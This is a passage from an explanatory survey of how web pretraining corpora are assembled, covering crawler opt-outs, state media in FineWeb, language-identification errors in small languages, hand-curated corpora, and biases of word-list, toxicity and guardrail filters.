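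The file is only a request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected it. They also point out that OpenAI uses a different crawler, ChatGPT-User, to fetch a page when someone asks about it in a chat. If a site blocks only GPTBot, its text can still end up in a conversation, and a company that trains on conversations may then train on that text.

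More websites began to refuse AI crawlers after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would obey robots.txt. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described a "rapid decline of the AI data commons" in the subtitle of *Consent in Crisis*. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. The rate for GPTBot varied widely by type of site.

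| Kind of site | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 most visited sites | 25.2% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| News outlets with high factual ratings | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual ratings | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual ratings | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral news outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning news outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning news outlets | 4.1% |

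The most likely explanation is money, since outlets that pay reporters have something to sell, while outlets that exist to spread a view gain when others copy it. The effect on a corpus can be large. If outlets with high and low factual ratings published equal amounts of text, refusals at the rates in the table would leave 44.6 pages from the first group for every 96.3 from the second, and the high-rated outlets' share would fall from half to 32%.

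FineWeb has changed in the same direction. Between a crawl from 2020 and one from 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of hyperpartisan content grew by a relative 29% on the right and 19% on the left. This comparison does not isolate the effect of refusals, because outlets also open, close and put up paywalls. The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, and another rater might classify outlets differently.

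FineWeb has improved by another measure, the share of text that passes the classifier its developers use to find educational material. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this share rose in their samples from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. A builder who watched only this measure would not notice that careful news reporting was disappearing.

Refusals also do not remove pages that have already been crawled. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb's educational subset drew from crawls before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. A developer who combines old and new crawls therefore gets these publishers' older pages but not their recent ones. For these sources, refusals worsen the value-lock that Bender and colleagues described.

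### State media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2

Li and colleagues measured how the mixture has changed for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that grades their independence, and matched 1,183 web addresses against FineWeb (mid-2013 to mid-2025) and FineWeb-2 (mid-2013 to mid-2024). They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They merged the database's seven grades into two, controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC).

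In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The first big jump came in late 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages held steady. In the second jump, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. They date this jump to late 2024, but in their crawl-by-crawl figures, it starts sooner, with the controlled share rising from 70% at the end of 2023 to 81% in early 2024, only months after the first wave of opt-outs.

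State propaganda has not flooded the English web, though the percentages can give that impression. State media made up 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. That works out to about 300,000 controlled pages and 470,000 independent ones in the first crawl, and about 350,000 controlled and 21,000 independent in the last. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages barely changed, from 0.14% to 0.18%. Nearly all of the change between these two crawls comes from the disappearance of independent public broadcasters.

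Another weakness is that Li and colleagues applied the 2025 independence grades to every year, although outlets' independence can change. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, counted as independent until 2025 and now counts as controlled. The controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 grades, so the trend does not depend on this choice. The explanation for the second jump is an inference from page counts, though it fits the refusal rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. The audit also leaves out private outlets, which make up most large outlets in countries such as the United States.

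In some smaller languages, state media make up far more of the text. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of state media pages | Controlled, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
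| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

Russian has far more state-controlled pages than Uyghur, but they make up a small share of a huge Russian collection. A high share of state media is not necessarily bad. In Māori, all of the state media comes from independent public broadcasters, whose professionally edited text may be among the best available in the language.

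FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, and about 17,000 of them come from state media outlets labeled "controlled". None comes from a state outlet labeled independent. The remaining 41.5% of the state media pages come from unlabeled outlets, so the controlled share of all Uyghur pages could be anywhere from 10.4% to 17.8%. The "controlled" label also does not identify which government controls an outlet. In the 2025 grades, it covers both China's own outlets and Radio Free Asia, an American government broadcaster with a long record of critical reporting in Uyghur. The Uyghur pages may therefore include official text from two opposing governments. Even together, these texts would leave out most of what Uyghurs themselves think.

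Li and colleagues also compared state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. They found 215,984 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. A model extracted factual statements from the articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics, of which more than 1,100 contained only Russian statements. One Russian article describes Crimea as rejoining Russia, while a Ukrainian one calls it an annexation. The counts were closer in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones, and nearly all topics had statements from both sides. A model that learned about Crimea only from English-language state media would be trained mostly on the Russian account.

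### What happens when a model retrieves state media

An assistant can also draw on state media through retrieval. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked four models from 2024 each question in several languages. In some runs, a model could retrieve articles only from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In others, it could retrieve articles from all the countries that claim the territory. The articles were either in English, for foreign readers, or in the country's own languages.

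The researchers measured bias by how much more often a model's answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the other claimants' languages. Agreement rates of 80% and 40%, for example, would give a gap of 100%. When models retrieved one country's English-language articles, the gap exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. The English articles may be more slanted, or the models may give English text more weight, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

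Retrieving from all claimants made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap for every model, and it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while retrieving from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues read agreement as factual accuracy, but retrieving Wikipedia articles will naturally bring answers closer to Wikipedia. The results on bias are more informative, though they come from models given only state media, whereas an ordinary search would also return private news and reference works. Training on state media can also shift a model's answers, but retrieval can do so without training.

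### What a builder can do, and what it costs

Developers can pay for text that publishers withhold. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, The Times, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. A licence to train on articles usually does not include permission to republish them, so outsiders cannot inspect that part of the corpus. Licensing also favours publishers large enough to negotiate, so it could bring national newspapers back into the training data but is unlikely to do the same for small groups of bloggers.

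Extra crawling can reach small sites if someone finds and checks them. Anyone can suggest addresses from which Common Crawl can start crawling, and 67 people had helped add over 4,700 non-English ones by September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Careful checking takes a lot of work. In a larger effort by the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ten native Arabic speakers spent about four months rating 30,000 domains, using a sample of 20 articles from each. After further checks, 18,200 domains remained.

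Some of the domains that Common Crawl dropped may have been worth keeping. It dropped every domain that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had rejected, and GPT-4o had rejected 28.9% of the domains that the Arabic speakers rated as medium quality, compared with 23.4% of those they rated low. The list also came from Common Crawl's own archives, so it contained no sites that were new to the crawler, and extra crawling can't add sites that block crawlers. The list could still help, because the three latest crawls included fewer than half of the domains that passed the quality checks, though some of the missing sites may have closed.

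The third option is to change the weights of sources already in the corpus. This needs no new text, but the sources need labels, and someone has to defend those labels. When State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, 58% of the American pages in the English collection, or about nine million, went from independent to controlled. A builder who favoured independent outlets would have had to reverse the weighting of all those pages.

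Weighting also works badly when one side has almost disappeared. To balance the two kinds of state media in the mid-2025 English crawl, a builder would have to keep only one controlled page in 16 or include each independent page about 16 times, which makes a model more likely to memorise those pages. Adding independent pages from older crawls would avoid the repetition, but many of their publishers have since asked not to be crawled. In Uyghur there are no pages with an independent label to repeat, and removing the controlled ones would remove a tenth of the language's text.

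## Finding and collecting text in smaller languages

Most web pages carry no label for their language, so corpus builders use a program to guess it from the text. The guesses are reliable for languages like English and Russian, but when a language has few pages online, most of the text the program assigns to it may be in another language or in no language. A corpus can therefore list hundreds of languages but contain little text written by speakers of the smaller ones.

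### From characters to a language label

The program, a classifier, first cuts a page into words and short sequences of characters. "Thing", for instance, contains "thi", "hin" and "ing", and "ing" is far more common in English than in Polish. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, describe the next steps in fastText, the type of classifier that most large corpora use. During its own training on texts in known languages, it has learned a list of numbers for every word and character sequence. It adds up the lists for everything on the page and computes from the total a score for each language it knows. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores s into shares that add up to 1:

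p(language k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a page scores 2.0 for Croatian, 1.8 for Bosnian and 0 for Slovenian, and no other language comes close. The classifier converts these scores to shares of 51%, 42% and 7%, and labels the page Croatian. The corpus builder then drops every page whose top share is below a threshold. HPLT 3.0 used a threshold of 50%, which would keep this page, while Google's multilingual corpus mC4 used 70%, which would drop it. A high threshold removes more pages from a language with close relatives than from one without them.

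A single threshold for all languages is therefore a poor choice. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sets one for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score of the pages with that label, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili the rule gives 0.3, which removes 64% of the pages labeled Swahili. Small test models trained on the remaining pages did better than models trained on all the pages, so a lot of the discarded text was probably not usable Swahili.

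### Why rare languages fill up with other pages

Suppose 100 of a million pages are in a certain language. A classifier finds 95 of them but also mislabels 0.1% of the other pages, about 1,000, as being in that language. Under 9% of the roughly 1,095 pages it returns are actually in the language. If 100,000 of the million pages were in the language, the same error rates would give 95,000 correct pages and 900 wrong ones, so about 99% of the collection would be correct.

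The general formula uses the language's share of all pages, x, the fraction of its pages that the classifier finds, r, and the rate of false alarms on the other pages, f:

share of right pages = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

The false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 95,000 for 90% of the collected text to be in the rare language.

In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) at Google trained classifiers to identify as many as 1,629 languages. The largest classifier had a median F1 score of 97.9% on test sentences. F1 combines the share of a language's text that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. They then ran a 224-language version, which had similar test scores, on about 100 billion web documents. For many of the smaller languages, human judges found that only around 5% of the collected text was in the right language.

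The misidentified pages follow patterns that differ by language. Half of the Oromo collection consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess", "essa" and "sa" are among the most common letter sequences in Oromo. Most of the Chechen collection was Russian written with a space between every two letters. People on the web also use Cherokee characters as decorative versions of Latin ones, so even a script that belongs to a single language doesn't reliably identify that language.

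Most of the Uyghur collection was Kazakh and Kyrgyz text in Arabic script, because the classifier had learned to recognise those languages only in Cyrillic. This kind of mistake harms Kazakhs and Kyrgyz who write in Arabic script, whose text is left out of their own languages' corpora, and Uyghurs, whose corpus consists mainly of other languages.

### The audit of 2021

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked the text in five public datasets by hand. They recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages, and sampled up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections. In 87 of the collections, less than half of the sampled text was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, which is spoken in Ghana.

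These faults had gone unnoticed partly because averages weighted by size hide problems in small languages. Across the audited languages in mC4, 72% of sentences were usable when every language counted equally. Weighting by size raises the figure to 93%, because eight large languages with nearly perfect text make up over 63% of the corpus. The 72% is not typical of mC4's languages, though, because the auditors deliberately looked at the smallest collections.

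The audit also showed that such a check can take little effort. In a sample from one dataset, volunteers who did not know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. They needed less than two minutes to spot a collection with nothing in the right language. Kreutzer and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for the false sense of progress that a long list of languages can create when nobody has looked at the text.

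### What FineWeb-2 and HPLT changed

FineWeb-2 covers more languages than any other response to these problems. Its developers used GlotLID, a classifier with about 1,880 language labels and additional labels for garbled files and unknown scripts. Without the additional labels, a classifier has to assign even a broken PDF to a language.

Penedo and colleagues then added a second check. For each language, they listed words that appeared in that language more than 85% of the time in their reference texts. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the pages contained none of the listed words. The team dropped those pages unless the web address pointed to the language, as "naija" does for Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers of three languages read 2,000 random pages each to test the method.

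| Language | Right pages among the 2,000 | Pages left after the word check | Right pages among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 1,389 (69%) | 1,431 | 1,358 (95%) |
| Gilaki, from northern Iran | 42 (2%) | 147 | 40 (27%) |
| Moroccan Arabic | 35 (2%) | 749 | 31 (4%) |

The check worked very well for Bavarian but hardly at all for Moroccan Arabic, which tens of millions of people speak. Penedo and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier's training data, which represented Moroccan Arabic poorly. They could have required more than one listed word per page, but that would have needed tuning by hand and might have removed many of the few pages in the right language.

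FineWeb-2 contains 1,868 language-script pairs. Only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 1,320 pairs, or 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online in these languages, and partly because of how the language classifier was trained. For many languages, the Bible was the only clean training text available, so the classifier recognises biblical prose more readily than other kinds of writing.

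Considerably fewer languages meet a stricter standard. Al Ghussin and colleagues studied the 297 languages with at least 500 usable documents that they could link to one country. Their reliance on web addresses misses some languages, but 500 documents is very few for a corpus.

HPLT 3.0 covers far fewer languages than FineWeb-2, and speakers of 23 of them inspected random samples. For 19 languages, Oepen and colleagues estimate that at most 6% of the documents were in the wrong language. The estimates were higher for Bosnian, at 66% to 75%, and Asturian, at 19% to 31%. Many of the misidentified Asturian documents were in Spanish.

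The Bosnian failure occurred because the classifier recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic script, according to Fedorova and colleagues, who work on the same project. Many Serbs write in Latin script, and the classifier labeled their pages Bosnian or Croatian. The new version, OpenLID-v3, recognises Serbian in both scripts and has a label for text that is not language. It also merges eight Arabic dialects into a single "Arabic" label. This prevents mistakes between dialects, but builders who rely on the classifier can no longer collect text in any one of the eight separately.

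### Testing classifiers on real web text

Developers usually test language classifiers on clean text, such as professional translations of encyclopedia articles. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from crawled web pages. More than 80 annotators, mostly researchers who work on their own languages, labeled the language of 373,230 lines of text, covering 109 languages. Anyone who annotated at least 100 documents could become a co-author, which gives speakers public credit that annotators often don't receive.

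GlotLID had an average F1 score of 96.5% on a standard set of clean translations and 68.6% on CommonLID. The first figure covers 204 languages and the second covers 96, so web text alone does not explain the drop. But CommonLID may well overstate how accurate the classifiers are. It uses pages that existing classifiers had already labeled, because having people read random pages until they found one in Gilaki was not feasible. Pages that every classifier missed could not enter the test, and some volunteers ran out of documents in their language.

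Large language models can also identify languages. On a mixed set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to GlotLID for 76 widely supported languages (91.8% against 93.5%) but was far behind on African ones (66.6% against 90.6%). GlotLID had an advantage because Bible translations are part of the test and also make up much of its training data. Newer language models may have narrowed the gap, but running one over billions of pages would still cost vastly more than running fastText.

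An easier remedy is to keep a page only if two classifiers agree on its language. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and HPLT 4.0 uses the method. On sentences from parliamentary debates, requiring agreement raised the share of "Serbian" labels that were correct from 95.0% to 98.4%, but lowered the share of Serbian sentences correctly identified from 54% to 29%. Among 110 Serbian web texts in Latin script, OpenLID-v3 by itself identified 55 as Serbian, while both classifiers did so for only four. On a collection of text from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two classifiers never agreed on the right language.

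The losses are uneven within a language too. Fedorova and colleagues read 50 Croatian sentences that the classifiers had mislabeled as Bosnian in the debates. In 36% of them, the mistake came from older word forms that belonged to the shared Serbo-Croatian standard and that standard Croatian has since dropped. Older people still use these forms, and they also appear in colloquial speech. A stricter check therefore favours schoolbook Croatian over the Croatian many people speak, even before any quality filtering.

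### Machine translation and copied encyclopedias

Web text in a smaller language can be machine-translated rather than written by a speaker. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The poor quality of these translations suggests that machines produced them, and they make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The originals tend to be low-quality English pages, so the content is often poor as well as the translation.

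In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the 143,708 pages that mC4 labels as Yiddish, a language about a million people speak. They used a second classifier, the web addresses and manual checks of hundreds of sites. Addresses with a Yiddish language code often belonged to sites that had automatically published the same page in dozens of languages.

| Pages that mC4 labels Yiddish | Share |
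|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 6.2% |

A better classifier would remove the Hebrew, which shares an alphabet with Yiddish, but not the machine translations, because they are in Yiddish, if imperfect Yiddish. The crawls behind mC4 predate today's chat assistants, so newer crawls could well contain a higher share of machine-written text.

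Wikipedia, which builders often treat as a safe source, caused a different failure. About a million people in Ghana speak Dagbani, which has little presence online. When Penedo and colleagues sorted their crawl by language, they found two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, most of which was English and German. Those two terabytes were equal to a tenth of the finished FineWeb-2 in all languages.

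Penedo and colleagues had expected their next filter to remove English pages mislabeled as Dagbani. The filter requires each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, which they had compiled from Wikipedia. But editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later, and many of these articles stay in English. The Dagbani list therefore contained English words, and the English pages passed. Classifiers often learn from the same Wikipedias, which may be why the pages were labeled Dagbani. Penedo and colleagues removed reference sections, articles in the wrong script and articles that looked English, then compiled the list again. With the new list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text labeled Dagbani.

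Some builders now add machine-translated text on purpose. HPLT's developers translate very good English documents into languages with little text. The results depend heavily on which documents are chosen. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports experiments with small models trained for 13 languages. Adding translations of random English pages hardly helped, while translations of selected high-quality pages raised scores by an average of 5.1%. Well-chosen translations can teach a model useful things, but as with MultiSynt/MT, they give the language's speakers no more influence.

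### Deciding what to put in

Four projects chose the contents of their corpora deliberately, as Bender and colleagues recommend, and they differ most in who did the choosing.

For Yiddish, Katz and colleagues picked nine sources themselves rather than use the crawl by default. Their corpus has 915 million words, about three times as many as mC4 labels as Yiddish. The Yiddish Book Center, an American library, supplied more than 12,000 scanned books under a research agreement, and these make up 79% of the words. Two discussion forums supply another 19%, and newspapers, Wikipedia and a Bible translation make up most of the rest.

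Permissions varied by source. One magazine approved non-commercial research, and for the archive of the newspaper *Forward* the team relied on a fair-use provision in its terms. For the forums, they collected only pages that anyone could open and followed the sites' crawling rules. They then removed usernames, dates and reply links and shuffled the text. This protects forum members from identification, but the team did not ask them for permission.

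Choosing texts by hand also decides whose Yiddish the model learns. Most people who speak Yiddish daily are now Hasidic Jews, while much of its printed literature is by secular writers of earlier generations. With four words from books for every one from a forum, the model will lean towards literary Yiddish by default.

The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that tried to choose sources for many languages at once. Its corpus, ROOTS (2022), has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants who knew a language or region nominated sources, which supplied 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters. The nominated sources had various licences, and nobody asked the people who wrote the crawled pages for permission.

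Involving speakers did not create text in languages that had little of it. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, while about twenty African languages of the Niger–Congo family together make up less than 0.1%. BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model that BigScience trained on ROOTS, performed about as well in English as the original GPT-3 and worse than the better models of 2022.

Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, relies more on the crawl and less on nominations. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text is not English. The text in smaller languages comes largely from FineWeb-2, so the mislabeled pages in that corpus may affect Apertus too.

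Apertus's developers did more than most to respect websites' consent. They checked which sites now refuse AI crawlers and also removed those sites' pages from older crawls, although refusals normally affect only later ones. They treated sites with no stated refusal as consenting. The larger of the two Apertus models, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well on multilingual tests as open-weight models of its size, but worse than the leading commercial models.

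Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the north of New Zealand, collected data from its community instead of the web. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of recordings. The broadcaster keeps the recordings and permits only uses that benefit Māori, under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship.

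This is an example of data sovereignty, the principle that a people should control the data it produces. It conflicts with the usual practice of releasing open corpora, which anyone can use for nearly any purpose. Supporters of Te Hiku's approach fear that a company could use an open collection to build a service and sell it back to the people who made the collection. The drawback of the restriction is that general assistants learn Māori from other sources, which Te Hiku doesn't control.

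Te Hiku reports that the speech recogniser it trained transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. A speech recogniser is not a language model, and a few hundred hours of speech contain only a few million words, far too few to pretrain a large language model. But the recogniser can help produce more text by transcribing decades of radio archives, which is a practical version of Bender and colleagues' suggestion about oral testimony.

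### Do such models lag behind?

Critics of choosing text by hand usually object that it produces worse models, and they often cite BLOOM. Penedo and colleagues add that nobody can design a separate process for every language. Some evidence on the quantity of text supports these objections. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the quality of a translation model's output in 21 languages with the data available for each. Output quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of usable text and 0.66 with the total amount of text. The best predictor, at 0.73, was the product of the two, which estimates the amount of usable text, so a large, messy collection can be more useful than a small, clean one.

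BLOOM's results are weak evidence, though, on whether nominated sources are worse than crawled ones, because no one trained the same model on an uncurated corpus of the same size. BLOOM was also trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, divided among 46 languages. The larger Apertus model had more than 200 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had about as few tokens per parameter as BLOOM and did about as well in English.

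Selection looks more useful in comparisons that hold more of these things constant. The DatologyAI Team trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Improving only the English half raised scores in the other languages by an average of 3.9%. When the team also designed a curation process for each language, the gain over the original data was 16.9%. All 13 languages are large, and even the smallest, Bengali, has 15 million documents in FineWeb-2. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result. Penedo and colleagues, who have no such interest, also found that datasets built by experts for a single language sometimes produced better models than FineWeb-2.

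For small languages, developers can avoid much of the trade-off by starting from a general model. Katz and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on their Yiddish corpus, mixing in some English to preserve its existing abilities. The training took 207 hours on one graphics processor. Across their set of Yiddish tests, the new model did better than the original Llama and four other open models of similar size, and its Yiddish contained fewer words and endings that sounded like German. They did not compare it with the largest commercial assistants, which may still write better Yiddish.

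A general model with a small, carefully chosen addition looks like the best available method for a language such as Yiddish, which has many books but few websites. It is less useful for a language that has neither books nor websites, because someone first has to record or write the text. Speakers can then set the terms on which others use it.

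## Removing pages by word list and toxicity score

After sorting pages by language, builders usually remove harmful ones, such as pornography and hate speech. They can delete any page that contains a term on a word list, or any page that a toxicity classifier scores above a chosen threshold. Both methods make a model less likely to produce abuse, but they also delete harmless pages, and some groups lose more harmless pages than others.

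### What C4's word list deleted

Google researchers built C4, a corpus of English web pages, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They deleted every page that contained any of about 400 terms on a public list. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was first made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. When a term on the list is used harmlessly, this filter removes a whole page rather than a single suggestion.

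Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had deleted 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The deleted pages were more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability

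(1 − q)ⁿ

If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 400-word page passes the filter 96% of the time, a 5,000-word page 61% of the time, and an 80,000-word novel about once in 3,000 times. Listed words tend to cluster on real pages, so the effect of length is weaker in practice, but the filter still removes a novel with one swear word just as it removes a page of abuse.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by vocabulary and found that largely sexual groups made up only 31%. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

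The word list deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data, assigned each page to its most likely variety of English. Pages in African American English survived at 62% of the rate of those in White-aligned English, lower than the 80% in the earlier four-stage example.

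These rates are rough. Pages in African American English are so rare in the crawl that mislabeled pages may make up much of the pages labeled as such, as they do in collections of rare languages. The comparison also does not match pages by subject.

African American English makes up 0.07% of C4, and without the word list its share would have been only about 0.11%. So despite the list's 42% removal rate, most of the shortage arose earlier, through who publishes on the web, what Common Crawl fetches, and C4's other rules, one of which drops lines without final punctuation.

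### Scores and thresholds

A classifier can take into account the words around a term. The best-known one is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained on forum comments that people had rated. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective's score is a probability from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 means that the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not that the text is more offensive, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

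Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, but the same threshold can remove very different shares of different corpora. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4's pages with a threshold of 0.2. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed 14% of their version with a more lenient threshold of 0.7. They started from C4 without the word list, which probably explains part of the difference. A builder who copies a threshold from someone else's corpus has to measure how much it removes from their own.

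Classifiers also learn false signals from the comments they are trained on. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) explains that in datasets of rated comments, the toxic label often coincides with features of African American English and with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A classifier trained on these datasets can treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

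Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and its operators won't directly help users move to another tool, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in research. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments that depend on it, including most of the experiments on harmful output described below.

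Most developers still use simple rules that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual content and personal data before pretraining. The developers of Apertus trained their own toxicity classifiers for nine major languages (*Apertus*, 2025). *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) adds that they left text in low-resource languages as it was. This step therefore removes no pages in those languages, but the model also learns from any abuse the pages contain.

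### The audit of June 2026

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared seven systems on sentences from about 100,000 English pages in Common Crawl. Four were pretraining filters: C4's word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, the classifier from the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three were guardrails, models that check what users ask a finished assistant and what it answers: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from the makers of a safety benchmark.

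The researchers identified mentions of gender and world regions in the sentences, partly by looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database. They then calculated how often each system flagged sentences mentioning each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
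| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. The table supports this for the guardrails, but among the filters only C4's list shows a large gap. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The guardrails' decisions also overlap with those of C4's list, so they are not fully independent evidence. Two guardrails scored about 0.5 with the list on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and Llama-Guard scored 0.25.

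Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. The filters together flag 100 sentences about A and 200 about B, and one word list flags 77 and 97 of these. The list's rate among flagged sentences is higher for A (77% versus 48.5%), but the list would remove a larger share of all sentences about B (9.7% versus 7.7%).

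The published figures also do not quite match the description of the sample. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences triggered none of the filters at the thresholds used for the table. This could be because the sample was selected using a different threshold.

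The regional results are weaker still. C4's list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central America, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Rates this close to 100% could come from a few pornographic sites that repeat the same phrases. The regional analysis covers only 9,975 sentences and includes any region with at least 50. Its confidence intervals may be much too narrow because they treat sentences from the same page as independent.

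Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each document. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They most often kept text because it gave practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

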